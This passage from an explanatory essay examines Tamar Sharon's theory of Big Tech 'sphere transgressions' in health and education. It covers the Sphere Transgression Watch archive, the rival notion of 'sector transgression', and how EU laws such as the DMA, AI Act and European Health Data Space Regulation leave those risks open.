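Outsiders such as Till have mostly applied the theory, while much of the criticism has come from people close to the project, including Stevens. In their 2025 article, Kraaijeveld and Sharon weigh benefits more openly than earlier work on the theory did. They grant at the start that the companies' influence is "sometimes beneficial to public health". They propose to judge it by its effects on whole populations and borrow John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows restrictions on freedom only to prevent harm to others. They argue that if a company's activities pose unacceptable risks to public health, a government has a moral reason to intervene, though it should still consider the benefits to patients.

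Showing harm is harder than pointing to a transgression, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Kraaijeveld and Sharon note that AI-powered health assistants may leave behind people with weak digital skills. An assistant built by a public hospital could do the same, so this is an objection to the tool, not to the company's presence. They also cite research showing that philanthropy can draw resources away from other areas of need. A critic would still have to show that the money for Parkinson's disease had this effect.

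The harm principle also doesn't cover part of what troubled Sharon about contact tracing. People can object that two companies overruled a government without proving that a decentralised app caused deaths. Illegitimate power and harm to health are separate charges, and a company could be guilty of either without the other.

Evidence is easiest to get for what Kraaijeveld and Sharon call "paying twice", where a government pays for a product that public money has already helped to create, because a contract normally states who owns an AI model trained on public data and what the public must pay to use it. Kraaijeveld and Sharon concede that some of these products might not exist without the companies, but they answer that a health service short of money could have spent the second payment on something else.

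## Who has used the Watch, and what has it changed in public and policy debate?

The best-documented users of the Watch are academics. According to Stevens and colleagues, the team held workshops around it in June and November 2022, which led to the 2024 special issue. That issue is the only research example Stevens, Sharon and van Gastel give when they list the site's uses in their section of Fahimi and colleagues' chapter. The launch clearly brought scholars together around an idea, but that is different from using the archive as evidence, and Stevens herself relied on interviews for her study of ResearchKit.

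Stevens, Sharon and van Gastel also report that team members have shown the Watch to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and to medical professionals at conferences. They don't say when this happened or what the officials did afterwards. They report that the Dutch radio station BNR and newspaper De Volkskrant, and the Swiss newspaper Le Temps, featured the site. They credit the coverage with "stimulating timely discussions", but give no dates or headlines and don't describe the discussions.

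The Dutch technology news site IO+ covered the Watch's launch in *You can now keep track of what Big Brother is watching*, in wording close to the university's own announcement. The headline suggests surveillance, which is an odd way to introduce a project meant to make people look beyond privacy. The programme for the PublicSpaces conference lists a twenty-minute keynote by Sharon, *Sphere Transgression by Tech Giants*, on 17 May 2022. PublicSpaces is a Dutch coalition that promotes public alternatives to commercial platforms, so the audience was probably already sympathetic to her argument.

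There is no documented case so far of the team's work changing a law, contract or purchase. In its CORDIS report for the year to June 2024, the team lists the archive, the theory and a research method as its three main contributions, but doesn't mention any such change. Officials can attend a presentation, and even quote it later, without changing a contract. Any influence would also be hard to trace, since a civil servant who negotiated harder after seeing the Watch would have no reason to cite it.

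Citations are easier to find, but they tend to be to Sharon's articles rather than to the Watch. *Data solidarity*, for example, cites her 2021 work when it describes how technology companies and their founders pay for research and set its agenda without the accountability of public funders. A reader could follow that citation without learning that the Watch exists.

### Sector transgressions

Outside Sharon's team, the researchers who have done most with the idea belonged to Global Data Justice, a project that ran from 2018 to 2023. According to CORDIS's *Global data justice in the era of big data*, the project aimed to understand what people in different parts of the world regard as just governance of data technologies. Ten months before the Watch went online, a conference abstract by de Souza and Martin (2021) mentioned "an ongoing project on sphere transgressions", so they took up the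 idea without the website.

Joan López Solano, Aaron Martin, Linnet Taylor and colleagues soon renamed sphere transgression "sector transgression". Their 55-page report, *Digital disruption or crisis capitalism?* (2022), examines how technology firms used the pandemic to move into health, education, security, transport, payments and identity services in Europe. It defines a sector transgression as the involvement of commercial actors in places where their business models, practices and ethics don't fit those of the people already working there.

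This definition avoids some problems with Sharon's. It doesn't require a digital sphere or proof of where a company's advantage came from, so it would cover a specialist contractor such as IDEMIA. But it also loses part of the moral argument. Walzer's theory explains why turning one advantage into another is unjust, whereas a poor fit with established practice isn't always unjust, because the practice can be bad. For example, a company that publishes its prices would fit poorly in a health sector that hides them, but patients might welcome it.

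The European Artificial Intelligence Fund, which supports civil society groups, commissioned the report. It is meant for people who want to act, and it proposes a sequence of "naming, blaming and claiming". Campaigners identify a transgression, work out who is responsible, and then press a claim through lawsuits, documentation and public campaigns. The Watch mostly helps with naming. Blaming requires research like Kerssens and van Dijck's on Bingel, and a lawsuit also requires that somebody has broken a law.

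In many cases there may be no such law. Taylor, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Why are sector transgressions so hard to govern?*, give three reasons why campaigners struggled during the pandemic. Companies used privacy and data protection to their own advantage, governments relaxed their controls on private provision of public services, and large, efficient infrastructure appealed to officials because it was cheap. The second reason is a problem for anyone planning to sue, because a government that has changed the rules has made the transgression legal.

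The term has since spread beyond Europe. *Transgressive Tech* (2026), a book of essays published in May, has authors from four continents and opens with a chapter by Taylor and five colleagues on what a sector transgression is. Later chapters cover border technology in Greece, COVID-19 apps in Colombia and payments in India. The book is the clearest sign that Sharon's idea has changed how other people work, although they have also altered the idea.

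### Three risks that EU law leaves open

The European Union regulates technology companies more heavily than most governments do. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, its Digital Markets Act (DMA) restrains "gatekeepers", the companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach their customers, and its Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms. In *Regulating Big Tech expansionism?* (2023), Sharon and the legal scholar Raphaël Gellert argue that this strategy is poorly suited to addressing sphere transgressions.

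Sharon presented the argument that November at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR). The institute's announcement, *Regulating Big Tech expansionism?* (2023), lists the same three risks as the Digital Good project: poor returns to the public sector, sectors reshaped to suit technology firms, and new dependencies on those firms. She and Gellert think the EU's rules don't properly address any of them.

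Sharon and Gellert trace the gap partly to European regulation's focus on data protection, which is of little use when a company gains influence without handling personal data, as Apple and Google did in contact tracing. European law also concentrates on civil and political rights, such as privacy and free expression, while the companies' expansion may do more damage to social and economic rights, for example by making a pupil's education worse even when the pupil's data is safe.

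Sharon and Gellert's last objection is to the emphasis on fair markets. They see health and education as parts of society that need protection from the market's way of working, and from technology's, rather than as markets that need fairer competition. More competition is a reasonable remedy when a few companies dominate online advertising. In education, a rule that made it easier for firms to compete for a school's business would improve the school's bargaining position, but it could also bring more firms into the classroom.

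They suspect that the mismatch is inherent in the EU's strategy, and the treaties help to explain why. *Questioning the Digital Markets Act's Legality* (Schrepel and de Boiscuillé, 2026) points out that the EU adopted the DMA under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise rules for the internal market. The AI Act and the European Health Data Space Regulation rest on the same article, together with Article 16 on data protection. The treaties leave the organisation of health services and the content of teaching largely to national governments. European lawmakers therefore have good legal reasons to treat a hospital's software as a market or data problem, and someone who wants to protect health care as a sphere may get further with Dutch lawmakers than with those in the EU institutions.

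### The rules in 2026

Sharon and Gellert published their article in August 2023, before the EU had finalized several of these laws. The final texts support their diagnosis better in some places than in others.

The European Health Data Space Regulation, in force since March 2025, deals most directly with what the public gets in return. It obliges hospitals and other holders of health data to make it available for approved purposes, including research and developing new products. Most of these duties apply from March 2029. A technology company can apply for a permit to use the data, just as a university can. It must work in a secure environment, may not use the data for advertising, and must publish its results within 18 months of finishing.

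The fee for access, however, must be in proportion to the cost of providing the data. If a company uses patients' records to build a profitable diagnostic tool, the Regulation gives the hospital no share of the profit and no discount on the tool. This resembles the problem of paying twice that Kraaijeveld and Sharon describe. Makers of wellness apps must open up their data too, so the exchange isn't entirely one-sided. But companies with more engineers and computing power will get more out of equal access than a regional hospital.

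Lawmakers have done more about dependence. Under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, cloud providers must help customers move to a competitor, and from January 2027 they will be barred from charging for the switch. The DMA can also cover cloud computing. The European Commission left cloud services out of its first list of gatekeeper services in 2023, but in November 2025 it opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

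These market rules reduce a risk that Sharon and Gellert say market rules don't address. Another part of the DMA requires Apple and Google to let outside providers use features of their phones' operating systems, subject to security safeguards. A rule like that might have helped France in 2020. So Sharon and Gellert are too pessimistic about competition law's ability to help a public body that cannot leave a supplier or work around it.

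But a right to leave is of little use to a ministry that has no alternative or lacks the staff to manage the move. In Leiden University's *EU wants to limit influence of Big Tech and strengthen its own* (2026), the legal scholar Reijer Passchier says Europe is in a "digital emergency". He says governments are using more and more of Big Tech's cloud services and AI applications even as they become more aware of the risks.

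The gaps in European law are clearest in the AI Act. It treats AI systems as high-risk if they mark pupils' work, decide who receives public benefits or help judges interpret the law, and many medical devices fall into the same class. Makers of high-risk systems must test and document them and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using most of them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which would leave the risks they cover almost unchanged.

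Sharon and Gellert draw the contrast between kinds of rights a little too sharply for this law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes education and access to health care, so an assessment of fundamental rights can take them into account. But each assessment concerns one system and the people it affects. A school could comply every time and still gradually rearrange its lessons around what the software can measure. The duties are also much the same whether the system comes from Google or from a university hospital, so they offer no way to object that one company already supplies half the sector.

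### Protecting a sector

Sharon wants the law to protect sectors as well as individuals. Stevens and colleagues write that data subjects and consumers need protection, but so do the values, expertise and purposes of each sphere. In her interview with Riemens, Sharon called for stricter regulation to set conditions for the companies' involvement. She accepted that platforms can be helpful but wanted the public to stay in control of their role. She said Google Classroom may have been useful during lockdowns, but schools have since become too dependent on it.

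The conditions remain vague. One aim stated at the start of the team's CORDIS report is a framework for collaboration between public research institutions and technology companies that would set such conditions. The framework in the results section is the theory of sphere transgressions, which helps people recognise a problem but doesn't tell a hospital what to put in a contract. The three risks suggest some terms. A hospital could demand free use of any tool trained on its patients' data, and a ministry could refuse to sign until it had a tested plan for leaving. Terms that protect teachers' say over how they teach would be harder to write.

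A law that protected spheres would also need someone to enforce it. A person whose data a company misuses can complain to a privacy regulator, and a firm that a gatekeeper shuts out can go to the Commission, but someone would have to complain on behalf of education. Teachers, parents and ministers could all claim that role, and they would often disagree, especially where the minister invited the company in. Existing bodies such as school inspectorates and medical councils seem the best candidates to enforce the law, because they already apply their sector's own standards.

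Natali Helberger, who founded the AI, Media and Democracy Lab in Amsterdam, raised a related problem on a panel with Sharon in November 2022. She spoke about the DSA, an EU law that covers harms to society as well as to individual users. It requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they pose to society, including to elections and public health. According to the IAS summary, Helberger doubted that platforms have the skills and time to examine themselves properly, and she pointed to their conflicts of interest.

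As an alternative, she discussed having independent researchers do the monitoring. They would need access to the platforms' data, but she asked whether "air and data" were all they needed. She wanted clear limits on what researchers may be asked to do, and conditions that would protect their independence and keep the work from dictating their research agendas. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request platforms' internal data through national regulators, but this doesn't settle who pays for their time.

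Sharon wants regulators to look for harms that the current rules overlook, while Helberger was concerned with who can look for them. Helberger's doubts apply to Sharon's proposals too. If a law required a study of how a company might change education, the company would be a poor choice to write it, and academics would need money and protection to do it instead. The DSA would rarely help, because its rules on the largest platforms mostly don't cover the cloud contracts and classroom software in the Watch.

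Sharon's broadest proposal is "digitalization without marketization". Riemens connects it with the public initiatives presented at the PublicSpaces conference, which gave a first idea of digital services protected from private companies. A publicly owned platform would address several of Sharon's complaints, since voters could hold someone responsible for it and the public would keep what it paid for.

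Public ownership would solve only some of these problems. Sharon's team has argued that digitalisation can change a sector for the worse even when nobody profits. In *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*, Lotje Siffels and Sharon examine the Dutch contact-tracing app, which the government developed itself. They argue that starting with a technology and then looking for problems it might solve does little harm in a start-up, where people value speed and playful experiment, but in public policy it pushes aside careful deliberation and the people who should take part in it. Civil servants can bring this habit into a ministry without any company's help.

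### Advising Brussels

Sharon can reach policymakers more directly than through the Watch. According to her Radboud University page, she belongs to the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the President of the European Commission, the institution that proposes EU laws. The group may not adopt her views, though, and the Commission may not follow its advice. She and Stevens also co-wrote a 2023 article, subtitled "Too big to succeed?", on the European Health Data Space when it was still a proposed law.

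Sharon's recent work deals increasingly with AI. Besides the article with Kraaijeveld, her 2025 publications include *Technosolutionism and the empathetic medical chatbot*, listed on Forum européen de bioéthique's *Tamar SHARON* page. In a public lecture released as a podcast in April 2026, Radboud Reflects' *The Digital Age* (2026), she discussed the wider belief that digitisation can solve problems in education and health care. The argument she made with Siffels applies easily to a ministry that decides to adopt AI before it knows what it will use it for.

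Dutch institutions now discuss Big Tech's role in public services much as Sharon would like. The Rathenau Instituut's *Achter de macht van big tech* (2025) describes growing concern about the companies' influence on education and health care, and in it the institute's director calls for reducing dependence and building digital autonomy. The institute's *Signalen digitale afhankelijkheid* (2025) gives examples of this dependence, such as family doctors' patient records that are stored on Amazon's servers through the software company Calculus.

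Sharon may have contributed to this change, but there are other explanations. *European Digital Sovereignty*, a legal commentary, points to growing American unilateralism, including the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. A Dutch or German supplier would solve much of the problem for people who worry mainly about that. Sharon would still ask whether that supplier was making decisions that belong to doctors and teachers.
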